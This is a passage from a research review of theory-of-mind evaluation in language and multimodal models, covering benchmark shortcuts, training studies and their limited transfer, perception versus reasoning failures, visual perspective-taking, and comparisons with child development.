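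The rule fails if we reverse the question and ask where Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks the pear is. The pear was in the crate when Aiden left, but he knows that Emma last saw it in the suitcase. Finding whichever of the named people left *first* always works in a story like this. He et al. say they chose the people in each question at random. In that case, the outermost person would be the first to leave in only a quarter of fourth-order questions, so the rule should be wrong much more than 1% of the time. Either the questions are less random than described, or Zhong et al. tested something closer to the first-to-leave rule.

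An even cruder rule could explain why fourth-order questions became the easiest. Suppose a model always answers with the object's location when the first of the five people left. If a question names *k* of the five at random, the first to leave is among them with probability *k*/5, which makes the answer right. Otherwise, the answer is still right if nobody moved the object before the first named person left.

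| Order | Crude rule, at least | Untrained model | Trained on fourth order only | Trained on first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 65.8% | 35.0% | 73.3% |
| Second | 40% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Third | 60% | 29.2% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 80% | 34.2% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The copy that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions scored 6 to 15 points above this minimum at every order, about what the crude rule plus some luck would produce. That doesn't prove the copy used the rule, especially since half of the HiToM stories include messages between characters. The copy trained on the first three orders must have learned something better than the rule, because it also did well on first-order questions.

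Whether the first-to-leave rule is a shortcut is debatable. It correctly summarizes how nested beliefs work in these stories, and a clever person might discover it. But it fails if someone returns or, like Sally, looks through a keyhole. Training only on stories where neither happens does not push a model to learn anything more general.

### An audit of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They gave a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to suggest rules. They wrote each rule as a short program and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option or the words it shares with the story, predicted which option was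 correct.

The audit flagged four datasets.

| Dataset | Rules found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | the object's place when the outermost person left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | for rooms, the only or most prominent room in the story; for containers, the last one mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | "yes" if the person whose knowledge is in question appears in the short version of the conversation; never the option that the text "does not provide" the information | 86% where the rules apply |
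| ToMi | the last container if the question contains "really" or "now"; the first if it contains "beginning" | 75% |

It found no such rules for OpenToM, ToMATO, *MMToM-QA* or *MuMA-ToM*. Zhong and colleagues suggest that questions about intentions are harder to answer by rule than questions that only require tracking where things are and who saw them.

The evidence is stronger for some of these datasets than for others. The ToMi question "Where is the apple really?" is about a fact, and the last container is the right answer. The ToMi rules therefore show that an overall score on ToMi can be high without reasoning about minds, but they don't show that the belief questions have a shortcut. Some of the FANToM questions are also about facts. A dataset that passes the audit may still contain shortcuts, because the audit can catch only rules that a language model generates, and Zhong and colleagues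 acknowledge that they may have missed some.

All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets are on the flagged list, so their negative result may be due more to the data than to the training method. To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on ExploreToM. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the method, but its HiToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam had seen a similar drop. Learning to pick the last container would explain the drop, because the right answer in HiToM is often an earlier one.

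But when Sclar and colleagues trained a Llama model on ExploreToM, its HiToM score nearly doubled, perhaps because they used almost ninety times as many examples as Sarangi and Salam. HiToM is also a poor test of whether gains carry over to new tasks, because a model could score well on it by using a shortcut.

### Training on the cleaner datasets

For their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues used the four datasets that had passed the audit. They compared supervised fine-tuning on answers alone with two versions of reinforcement learning, one where the model wrote out its reasoning first and one where it answered directly. They also used the same seven-billion-parameter models to run AutoToM, which does inverse planning without training on the questions.

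| Test | Untrained | AutoToM | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, direct answers | Reinforcement learning, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (stories) | 46.4% | 56.9% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | – | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| *MMToM-QA* (video and text) | 45.0% | 56.9% | 74.3% | – | 83.3% |
| *MuMA-ToM* (video and text) | 43.3% | 59.1% | 75.2% | – | 81.1% |

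Reinforcement learning with written reasoning did best on all four. Its 83.3% on *MMToM-QA* is high for such a small model. Liao and colleagues measured 73.8% for GPT-5.4 without extra training and 83.0% for AutoToM with the much larger GPT-4o. People score 93%. The small model still reached 78.5% when it was trained and tested on text alone, so most of the gain did not depend on the video.

This is not yet evidence of transfer, though. Zhong and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of each multimodal dataset to training and 20% to testing. Since *MMToM-QA* asks several questions about each video, the training data probably included most of the test videos, unless the researchers kept questions about the same video together. The test set has only 120 questions, so the nine-point lead over supervised fine-tuning amounts to about eleven questions. The comparison with AutoToM is also uneven, because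 AutoToM scored 56.9% without training on the benchmark, while the model that scored 83.3% had trained on other questions from it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Without written reasoning, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM. Nearly all of the gap came from questions about a character's attitude to an event, where reinforcement learning scored 36%, no better than the untrained model, and supervised fine-tuning scored 65%. On the other six question types, both methods averaged about 86%. With written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached 76% on attitude questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reinforcement learning work well together, but they did not try supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, because good examples of reasoning are expensive to collect. That experiment would show whether reasoning alone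 could account for the gain.

Zhong and colleagues also checked the quality of the reasoning by removing the final answers and giving the reasoning on OpenToM to the untrained model. The reasoning evidently contained useful information, since the model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. But Lu and colleagues had found an even larger rise with the same test after training on HiToM and ExploreToM, so helpful explanations do not rule out shortcuts.

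### Four tests of transfer

Zhong and colleagues tested transfer in several ways, the easiest of which was a change of setting. The model trained on *MMToM-QA*'s apartments averaged 80.9% in five new environments, including a medieval castle and outer space, slightly below its 83.3% in the apartments. The model with supervised fine-tuning dropped further, from 74.3% to 67.0%. Results were similar when GPT-5 rewrote the OpenToM stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport. Neither model, then, had simply memorized apartments. But the questions kept the same form and underlying logic, so a rule that worked in the apartments would also work in the new settings.

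Another test used reversed stories. GPT-5 changed a few decisive words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed too. Reinforcement learning with reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2% on OpenToM, and supervised fine-tuning from 83.1% to 66.0%. If *a* is the accuracy on the original stories and *c* the accuracy on the reversed ones, a model must have got both versions right in at least *a* + *c* − 1 of the pairs. As a share of the originals it got right, that is at least

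(*a* + *c* − 1) / *a*,

or 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised fine-tuning. On ToMATO, the figures were 84% and 70%. The reasoning model therefore usually responded to the words that mattered. This is good evidence against shortcuts that ignore those words, although the stories and questions were otherwise familiar.

A harder test was to train the model only on first-order questions and evaluate it on second-order ones. On OpenToM's second-order questions, the model scored 74.3% after reinforcement learning and 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 45.7% before training. This result is more convincing than the similar one on HiToM because OpenToM passed the audit. The trained models also scored lower on second-order questions than on first-order ones, as one would expect if they were reasoning about nested beliefs.

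The most demanding test was to train on OpenToM and test on a different dataset. Reinforcement learning raised the score on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%. On ExploreToM, the scores rose from 62.0% to 71.0% and 63.5%. To see how far the training carried over, we can compare these gains with those from training on the target itself. If *U* is the untrained score, *T* the score after training on something else and *D* the score after training directly on the target, the share of the gain that carried over is

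(*T* − *U*) / (*D* − *U*).

| Reinforcement learning on | Tested on | *U* | *T* | *D* | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7% | 74.3% | 87.7% | 68% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% | 94.3% | 28% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% | 90.0% | 13% |

About two thirds of the gain carried over to higher-order questions within the same dataset, but little of it carried over to ToMATO. ExploreToM is a weak test of transfer because the audit found that simple rules about rooms and containers are enough to answer most of its questions, so a model could improve there just by keeping better track of objects. ToMATO is therefore the only clean test across datasets, and the gain there was 2.9 points. That is hardly larger than the best result in Sarangi and Salam's study, 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they counted as no transfer.

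The two studies' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions. Both found large gains on familiar material and small gains, if any, on an unfamiliar dataset without known shortcuts. But Zhong and colleagues also show that better data and written reasoning make the gains more robust within a dataset.

### Later and larger studies

Oh and colleagues' October 2026 study of if–then rules is the closest later check on Zhong and colleagues' results. They trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On OpenToM's location questions, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% after reinforcement learning with free reasoning and 82.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% and 92.1%, respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore had a smaller advantage than in Zhong and colleagues' results, and none in the larger model, though location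 questions are among the easier ones in OpenToM. Oh and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, so their scores don't measure transfer between datasets.

The best evidence for transfer in text comes from *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models on only 700 questions. Experts wrote the questions to prevent shortcuts such as matching words between the question and the options. One version of the training mainly rewarded correct answers. The full version also rewarded reasoning that moved in order from social cues to mental states, goals and a response, stayed true to the story and avoided repetition. The table shows the eight-billion-parameter model's results on six tests it had not trained for.

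| Test | Untrained | Rewarded for answers | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM (mental states and the behaviour that follows) | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| SocialIQA (everyday situations) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |

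In this study, some gains carried over to other researchers' tests, and much more than in the earlier studies, but they were very uneven. The gains on MotiveBench and EmoBench look larger than they are. The untrained model scored higher on both when it answered without reasoning first, and compared with those scores, the gains are only about half as large. SimpleToM may mostly measure whether a model considers the character's mental state without being prompted. GPT-5's score on it rose from 73.6% to 99.2% when the task explicitly included the mental state, so the training may have taught the small model to use an ability it already had.

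Rewarding the reasoning made the most difference on HiToM. For the four-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the answers lowered the HiToM score from 56.2% to 52.8%, while the full reward, which also covers reasoning, raised it to 65.8%. Rewarding only the answers may have strengthened a shortcut. The full reward is no longer a simple rule, however, because it needs other language models to judge the reasoning, including one trained on 20,000 pairs of good and bad examples.

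### Transfer between video datasets

There is less evidence from video. In *GRASP*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out who is looking at, pointing at or responding to whom. They generated 290,000 questions about 46,000 clips and added a reward for mentioning the right people in the reasoning. They tested the models on their own benchmark and on three others, which include questions about whom a speaker is addressing and what happens in a television scene.

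| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP-Bench (their own) | 38.3% → 50.4% | 43.0% → 52.6% |
| MMSI | 59.7% → 60.1% | 61.6% → 62.1% |
| Online-MMSI | 55.9% → 56.0% | 55.2% → 56.9% |
| TVQA+ | 71.9% → 73.2% | 70.6% → 70.9% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as generalization, but large amounts of training on gaze and gesture raised scores on the other benchmarks by at most 1.7 points, even though some of the training clips came from the same source as TVQA+. They are more accurate in their abstract, where they say that the training maintained performance on other tests. A survey, *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*, mentions a more favourable case, in which fine-tuning Video-ChatGPT to find relevant moments in social videos significantly improved its score on Social-IQ 2.0.

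Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved the clearest transfer between video datasets in *Video-Only ToM*, by adjusting the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it answered questions, without retraining it. They calculated the adjustments from EgoToM, a set of first-person recordings of everyday activities, by comparing the model's activations for right and wrong answers, and for clear and deliberately corrupted video. They then used the same adjustments when testing the model on *MMToM-QA* without its text. Accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%, compared with 70.7% when they calculated the adjustments from *MMToM-QA* itself. By the measure above, 73% of the gain carried over from real recordings to simulated households.

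That is a large share, but we can't tell what carried over. Some of the adjustments make the model rely more on the video and less on the wording of the question, which would help with almost any question about a video. General training may also have already supplied much of what the model needed, as in the earlier experiment on attention heads. Liu and colleagues also improved a version with 72 billion parameters, from 43.6% to 59.8% on questions about beliefs, but tested it only on EgoToM.

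### What a convincing test would require

A convincing test would train a multimodal model on one dataset and test it on another, built by different people and with different kinds of scenes and questions. Both datasets would need to pass an audit for shortcuts, and no test video should appear in training. The test should also include questions where known shortcut rules give the wrong answer. In the workshop story, the question about Aiden, Benjamin and Emma distinguishes tracking beliefs from following the outermost-person rule. Letting Charlotte come back in time to see Aiden move the pear would make the first-to-leave rule fail too.

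The experiment would also need control models. One control could train on the same number of questions about the same videos, but with questions about things other than mental states, such as where objects are. If it improved as much on the new test as the model trained on social questions, the gain would come from better reading or better use of video. Another control could train on the social questions with blank images, a method Ye and colleagues used in their study of visual search, to show how much the model learns from text alone.

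The test also has to be large enough to detect small gains reliably. For a gain like the 2.9 points on ToMATO, each model would need to answer about 3,500 questions if the two were tested on separate samples, or fewer if both answered the same questions. Finally, the trained model should be compared with AutoToM or a similar system on the unseen dataset, using the same underlying model for both. Inverse planning scored 26 points lower on *MMToM-QA*, but it had no training to carry over, so the gap might shrink or reverse on a test that is new to both.

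## Do models fail at seeing the scene or at reasoning about minds?

When a model answers a question about a video wrongly, it may have missed what the people in it did, or it may have reasoned badly about them. In one *MMToM-QA* question, the model must decide whether Emily, who walks past a wine glass, wants the glass or a cupcake. A model that doesn't detect the glass can't infer anything from her walking past it, and more training on belief puzzles won't change that. It needs better vision or more frames of the video. If it detects the glass and still answers "wine glass", its reasoning needs to improve.

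Between seeing the scene and reasoning about minds, a model also has to work out what the person in the scene can see. It might list every object in a kitchen correctly and still fail to infer that a cabinet door hides one of them from someone in the room.

### How far models are behind people

Several recent tests with pictures or video include human scores. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has 2,335 four-option questions about short films with human actors. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is set in the video game Minecraft, where three AI-controlled characters make things like boats and chests, and one of them sometimes secretly obstructs the others. The model either takes the place of one character or watches a video of all three. *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues) uses mime performances, which have no speech and no real objects. *GroupToM-Bench*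 (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines dialogues with still pictures to test whether models understand groups as well as individuals. The newest test, *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), has questions about emotions in clips from video-sharing sites, including what one person thinks another feels.

| Test | Date | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoMentS | 2025 | 86.3% | 67.7% (LLaVA-Video-72B) |
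| SoMi-ToM, as a character | June 2025 | 90.0% | 59.5% (GPT-4o) |
| SoMi-ToM, as an onlooker | June 2025 | 93.3% | 82.9% (GPT-4o) |
| MimeQA | 2025 | 86.0% | 38.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GroupToM-Bench, individuals | June 2026 | 90.2% | 76.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GroupToM-Bench, groups | June 2026 | 89.2% | 56.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| AffToM | November 2026 | 88.8% | 63.6% (GPT-5.5) |

Fan and colleagues report that the average model scored 40.1 points below people on SoMi-ToM as a character and 26.4 points below as an onlooker. These averages include small models that did little better than guessing. The best model's gaps were smaller, at 30.5 points as a character and 10.4 as an onlooker.

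Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The AffToM result is harder to explain by the model's age, since GPT-5.5 is a 2026 model and still scored 25 points below people. On questions about what one person thinks another feels, it scored 52.1%, compared with 84.6% for people.

### Taking the pictures away

Researchers can measure how much vision contributes by removing it. On the MoMentS benchmark, LLaVA-Video-72B scored 62.1% with only a transcript of the dialogue and 67.7% when it also had the video. InternVL2.5-78B rose from 52.2% to 61.5%. Across models, video added about eight points on questions that depend on body language, but less than four on those that depend on speech. Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that vision helps but that models integrate it poorly.

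The same seems to be true of sound. A recording contains tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. Yet only one of three models did better with video and sound than with video and a transcript, and only by half a point.

However, a model that does only slightly worse without the pictures may be ignoring them, or the words alone may be enough to answer the question. Either could explain why Zhong and colleagues' trained model scored only about five points lower on *MMToM-QA* without the video. Testing people without the pictures too helps to tell the two explanations apart.

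Tang and colleagues tested people and models on GroupToM-Bench with and without the picture. Without it, people lost 4.0 points on average, GPT-4o lost 1.9 and the small model Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.5. The researchers take this as evidence that models barely use visual cues. But vision explains very little of the gap between people and GPT-4o. On the group questions, people led by 39 points with the picture and by 37 without it, so most of GPT-4o's difficulty must lie in how it handles the dialogue.

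GPT-4o's mistakes fit this conclusion. In some scenarios, everyone privately dislikes a plan but supports it because they think the others want it. When asked to predict what a group would decide, GPT-4o tended to expect a sensible consensus, which accounted for 48% of the errors the researchers examined. They suggest that safety training may make models reluctant to predict that a group will do something harmful or irrational. If so, some of these errors would not be caused by poor vision or poor reasoning.

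The scoring rule can also change how much the pictures seem to matter. In *MultivationBench*, a model reads captions, looks at a series of pictures and selects every motive that applies. Without the pictures, Gemini-3-Flash got 13.6% of the questions exactly right, down from 35.7%, but its score with partial credit fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%. From the captions alone, it could apparently find some of the right motives but seldom all of them. Removing the pictures hardly lowered Grok-4.1-Fast's score by either measure.

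### Describing the scene in words

The reverse method is to give the model a correct description of the scene, so that any mistakes it still makes can't come from poor vision. The comparison of GPT-4o with AutoToM on *MMToM-QA* came close to this. Both worked from the same written summaries of the videos, so AutoToM's large lead came from how it used them.

When a model takes the place of a character in SoMi-ToM, it also gets much of what it needs in writing, including the characters' messages, feedback from the game and the rules for making each item. It then has to say which materials someone has. In one typical error, a character makes 12 planks and uses 4 for a crafting table, but the model answers that 12 are left. In another, a character says it plans to collect 3 logs and later mentions having 2, but the model counts 3. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their average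 score from 40.6% to 49.9%, and GPT-4o's from 35.6% to 59.5%.

These mistakes come from losing count rather than from misreading the scene. They also have little to do with reasoning about minds, because the correct answer is whatever the game's inventory lists, even if the character wouldn't know it. A low score on a theory-of-mind test can therefore come from poor memory or arithmetic.

For AffToM, Hu and colleagues added subtitles to the video frames. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 63.6% to 68.2%, still about 20 points below the human score. Subtitles don't describe what happens on screen, so some of the remaining gap could come from failures to see the scene correctly.

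The errors on AffToM give a better idea of the cause. In one story, a wife sees a forged medical report and wrongly believes that her husband is infertile. He thinks she feels wronged. Later he sees her find the real report and infers that she feels guilty. Some questions are about the same people before and after such a discovery, and models did better on the later ones. Hu and colleagues examined the wrong answers of two open models and found that the most common error on the earlier questions was using information that came out only later. A model can make this mistake only if it has taken in the later event, so it fails at leaving out what a person doesn't know yet.

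### Asking about the scene first

Researchers can also ask separate questions about what is happening and what people think. Li and colleagues did this with the mimes, asking some questions only about what a mime is holding or doing and others about intentions, beliefs and feelings.

| Question | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined object or activity | 89.8% | 28.4% | 4.4% |
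| Intention behind an action | 87.3% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Theory of mind across the whole video | 93.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% |

Gemini scores higher on questions about the mimes' minds than on questions about their actions, which would be odd if it inferred the minds from the actions. The reason may be that the theory-of-mind questions are much easier to guess without the video (last column). The video adds about the same to both scores, 24 points for objects and 23 for minds.

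The researchers traced 40% of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on 20 of the videos to misidentified objects. In one scene, a girl throws a firecracker and a boy falls down. The model answered that a flower pot had fallen on his head. In another, it answered that a mime was swinging on a trapeze, but when the question mentioned the two imaginary children he had lifted up, it correctly answered that he juggled them. Here the model could follow the story once the question identified what was in the scene. But mime is an extreme case, since viewers have to infer every object from the performer's movements.

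A model also has to separate what it perceives from what a character perceives. *MuSeToM* (2026) describes PercepToM, a 2024 project that tests this in text with separate questions about who perceived what and what they would then believe. *MuSeToM* adds the question of whether a new sight, sound or smell is strong enough to change what someone already believes.

### Seeing from someone else's position

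Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see a thing, and level 2 is knowing how it looks to them. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024) illustrates level 2 with a number on the floor that looks like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. People take longer to answer level 2 questions when the other person's view differs from their own, seemingly because they have to mentally rotate the scene.

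In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared visual perspective-taking with reading intentions. For the level-2 questions, they photographed a doll facing a few cans and asked how the cans looked to the doll. None of the 37 models scored above chance (29%). But all of them beat chance on 100 questions about people's intentions, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. Larger models were better at intentions but no better at perspectives, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated.

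Gao and colleagues argue that models that had failed to see the cans properly would have guessed and scored around chance, whereas these models scored below chance because they described their own view. This is good evidence that the models saw the cans. But a model that saw the cans and couldn't tell which way the doll was facing might also describe its own view.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether models could see the scene correctly in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. Their Rotating Figure task shows a person in a room from above, with a letter or number on the floor. In early trials, models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow. Even then, OpenAI's o3 correctly named the colour of the wall in front of the person in only 72% of pictures. Its accuracy was 80% when ambiguous pictures, in which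 the person faced a corner, were excluded.

Two of the questions have simple geometric answers. Let (*f*ₓ, *f*ᵧ) be the direction the person faces and (*d*ₓ, *d*ᵧ) the direction from the person to the symbol, with *x* pointing right and *y* pointing up in the picture. The symbol is in front of the person if

*f*ₓ*d*ₓ + *f*ᵧ*d*ᵧ > 0,

and on the person's left if

*f*ₓ*d*ᵧ − *f*ᵧ*d*ₓ > 0.

For example, if the person faces the right-hand wall, in direction (1, 0), and the symbol is at (2, 1), the results are 2 and 1, so the symbol is in front of the person and to their left. A solver that calculated answers this way would do equally well at every angle if it read the picture correctly, but the models' accuracy varied with the angle. The columns below show how far the person's view was turned from the model's, and guessing would give 50%.

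| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front or behind? (level 1) | o3 | 73.7% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| | o4-mini | 99.1% | 82.4% | 83.6% | 97.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Left or right? (level 2) | o3 | 60.9% | 56.4% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| | o4-mini | 86.5% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 77.9% | 59.3% | 44.4% | 19.1% |

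GPT-4o usually gave left and right from its own viewpoint, so it did badly when the person faced the opposite way. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better with opposite views than with sideways ones. Prunty and colleagues suspect that these models reversed what they saw, for example by swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, which doesn't work for someone standing side-on. When a question combined left and right with how the symbol looked, o3 scored 77% for similar views and 31% for opposite ones.

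Poor vision may still explain some of this. In the left-right question, the symbol was always close to the person's line of sight, so a small error in judging the angle could reverse the answer without changing the answer to "in front or behind". In questions about how a symbol looked to someone standing side-on, the symbol lay on its side in the picture, but the researchers had only checked that models could read upright symbols.

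Their other experiment, the Director task, avoids these problems because it also works without a picture. A director stands behind a shelf of objects and asks for one of them, such as the smallest star. Some compartments have a solid back, so the director can't see inside them. If the smallest star is in one of these, the right choice is the smallest star that the director *can* see. In the text version, a table lists the objects and marks every hidden compartment as blocked.

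Models did better with the table than with the picture, so vision caused some errors. But the pattern was similar in both. Across both versions, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the request, but only 37% of the time when one did. o4-mini scored 66% and 17%. The models evidently failed to use information they had in writing. As with literal and functional theory of mind, a model that can say what someone can see may still fail to act on it. Prunty and colleagues didn't test people on these versions. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how newer models would do.

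### Following a gaze

Some failures occur before any reasoning about minds is needed. For *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human Gaze?* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues photographed an actor looking at one of two to four objects on a table. They named the objects and asked 111 models which one the actor was looking at. Only 20 did significantly better than the 42% expected from guessing. Four of the best, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, stayed below 55% accuracy over thousands of attempts.

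The four models were not just guessing. Three of them did worse when the objects were closer together, and all four lost more accuracy with extra objects than guessing would explain. The wording of the question made little difference. Zhang and colleagues see the beginnings of real gaze-following in this pattern. It is what one would expect if the models could read gaze direction only roughly. Such a model can't reliably tell what someone wants from a glance at one of two neighbouring cups, however well it reasons about desires.

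### Attempts at repair

If poor vision is the problem, training on suitable videos might fix it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 80% of the mime questions and tested it on the rest. Its overall score rose from 22.5% to 26.6%, and its theory-of-mind score from 44.4% to 55.6%, but it still identified only 7.1% of the imagined objects and activities. The model got better at answering questions about the mimes without getting better at seeing what they were doing. However, the test was small, and the theory-of-mind scores are consistent with an increase from 8 to 10 correct answers out of 18.

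The researchers then added labels for the mimes' movements to the prompt. A separate program tracked each mime's posture and assigned one of 60 action labels every ten seconds.

| Questions | Without action labels | With action labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined object or activity | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Working memory | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| Theory of mind | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| Social judgement | 34.5% | 24.1% |
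| All | 16.8% | 16.2% |

Li and colleagues consider the gain on objects important because fine-tuning had not achieved it. But the gain is consistent with a rise from one correct answer to three out of 43, which could easily be chance. The labels are a plausible cause of the losses. The program sometimes labelled a quarrel as "nausea or vomiting condition", and the model then based its account of the scene on that label. Better information about bodies may well help, but a short list of literal labels can mislead a model about what people mean by their movements.

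Training on gaze and gesture had a similarly narrow effect on the GRASP models, which barely improved on other benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues got a larger gain by training the model to reason from a particular person's point of view. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on examples that went from visible clues to a character's state of mind and then to an answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering correctly, taking the right character's viewpoint, and making claims that matched the events. With the same number of frames as before, the model's score on AffToM rose from 49.3% to 59.3%. On questions about what one person thinks another feels, its score rose from 37.2% to 50.6%, close to GPT-5.5's score.

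So the small model could already see enough to answer many more of the questions. It may also have learned the style of the questions, because the same automated process generated the training and test sets. But its scores also rose on other tests, by 4.9 points on Social-IQ 2.0 and by 6.5 on the text-only HiToM. Neither gain is easy to interpret, because small models tested by Villa-Cueva and colleagues could answer more than half of the Social-IQ 2.0 questions without any video, and HiToM has known shortcuts.

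Giving models more frames might also help. On AffToM, all the models that Hu and colleagues tested with different numbers of frames improved sharply between no frames and eight. Larger models generally kept improving up to 64, while smaller ones levelled off after 16. On MoMentS, Villa-Cueva and colleagues found no benefit from simply adding frames. The longer clips in that test last six and a half minutes on average, so 64 evenly spaced frames are about six seconds apart, and a meaningful glance can easily fall between two of them. Villa-Cueva and colleagues propose choosing frames that show faces, hands and changes of gaze, and linking each remark to its speaker. Gao and colleagues think that level-2 perspective-taking may need a different architecture, with an explicit model of the scene that the system can view from other positions. Neither group has tested its proposal.

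## How closely do models match human social cognition?

Better vision and reasoning would raise a model's score, but a model can match people's scores and still differ from them in other ways. "Human-like" has at least four meanings, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Same score | how many questions people and models answer correctly |
| Same order of difficulty | which questions are hardest for each |
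| Same errors and graded judgements | which wrong answers each gives, and whether the model is unsure where people disagree |
| Same process | how each gets from someone's behaviour to a conclusion about their mind |

Suppose a child and a model both answer eight of ten Sally-Anne questions correctly. If the child fails two second-order questions and the model fails two first-order ones, only their scores match. If both fail the second-order questions, their order of difficulty matches too. Their errors still differ if the child answered with Sally's own belief and the model replied that nobody could know.

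The main distinction Hu, Sosa and Ullman make in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* is between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. They compare theory of mind to multiplication. A program that looks up products in a long table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, as long as the numbers are in the table. In their view, researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly compare answers, while sceptics use altered stories to show that the computation differs, so both can be right.

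### How psychologists describe the human ability

The best-known order of difficulty comes from a set of tasks for young children by the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu.

| Step | What the child has to understand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | people can want different things | You like the apple, but Sam likes the chocolate. Which will Sam pick? |
| Diverse beliefs | people can believe different things about the same situation | You think the ball is under the bed, but Sam thinks it is in the cupboard. Where will Sam look? |
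| Knowledge access | someone may not know a fact that you know | Sam has never opened this drawer. Does he know what is in it? |
| False belief | someone can believe something untrue | the Sally-Anne test |
| Hidden emotion | someone can feel one thing and show another | Sam is upset but doesn't want his friends to notice. How does he feel, and how does he look? |

Hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have followed this order. The last step, understanding hidden emotion, comes well after the false-belief test. In *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024) cite a study in which half of children aged 6 to 7.5 and 79% of those aged 7.5 to 11.5 passed the hidden emotion task. Sarcasm is harder still, and in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues report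 that only 41% of typically developing children in the older age range solved a sarcasm task.

The order in which children come to understand mental states varies with culture. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand that someone can lack knowledge before they understand that people can hold different beliefs, while American children learn these in the opposite order. This is possibly because Chinese parents talk to their children more about what people know, and American parents more about what people think. A model that departs from the American order may therefore still resemble people. Deaf children of hearing parents follow the same order as hearing children in their country, but often reach the later steps years afterwards because they miss much of the talk about minds around them.

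Children also acquire Flavell's two levels of perspective-taking in a fixed order. From about age two, they know that other people can see different things. The standard test of whether they understand how things look to someone else is Jean Piaget's Three Mountain task, in which a child studies a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows another person's view. Children of about four tend to pick their own view, and most start to choose the correct one reliably at seven or eight.

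Several recent benchmarks use ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), a taxonomy based on a review of tests for young children. It lists seven kinds of mental state: desires, beliefs, emotions, knowledge, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and the meaning behind non-literal remarks. CoMMET and MoMentS cover all seven, and ToMBench covers six. The taxonomy makes gaps in a benchmark easy to spot, but it doesn't rank the seven by difficulty, so we can't tell from a model's scores alone whether its strengths and weaknesses are human-like.

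Psychologists also disagree about how people infer others' mental states. *Theory of Mind after Severe Acquired Brain Injury* describes the two main accounts. According to theory-theory, people apply general principles about how minds work, much as a scientist applies a theory. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own reactions as a guide.

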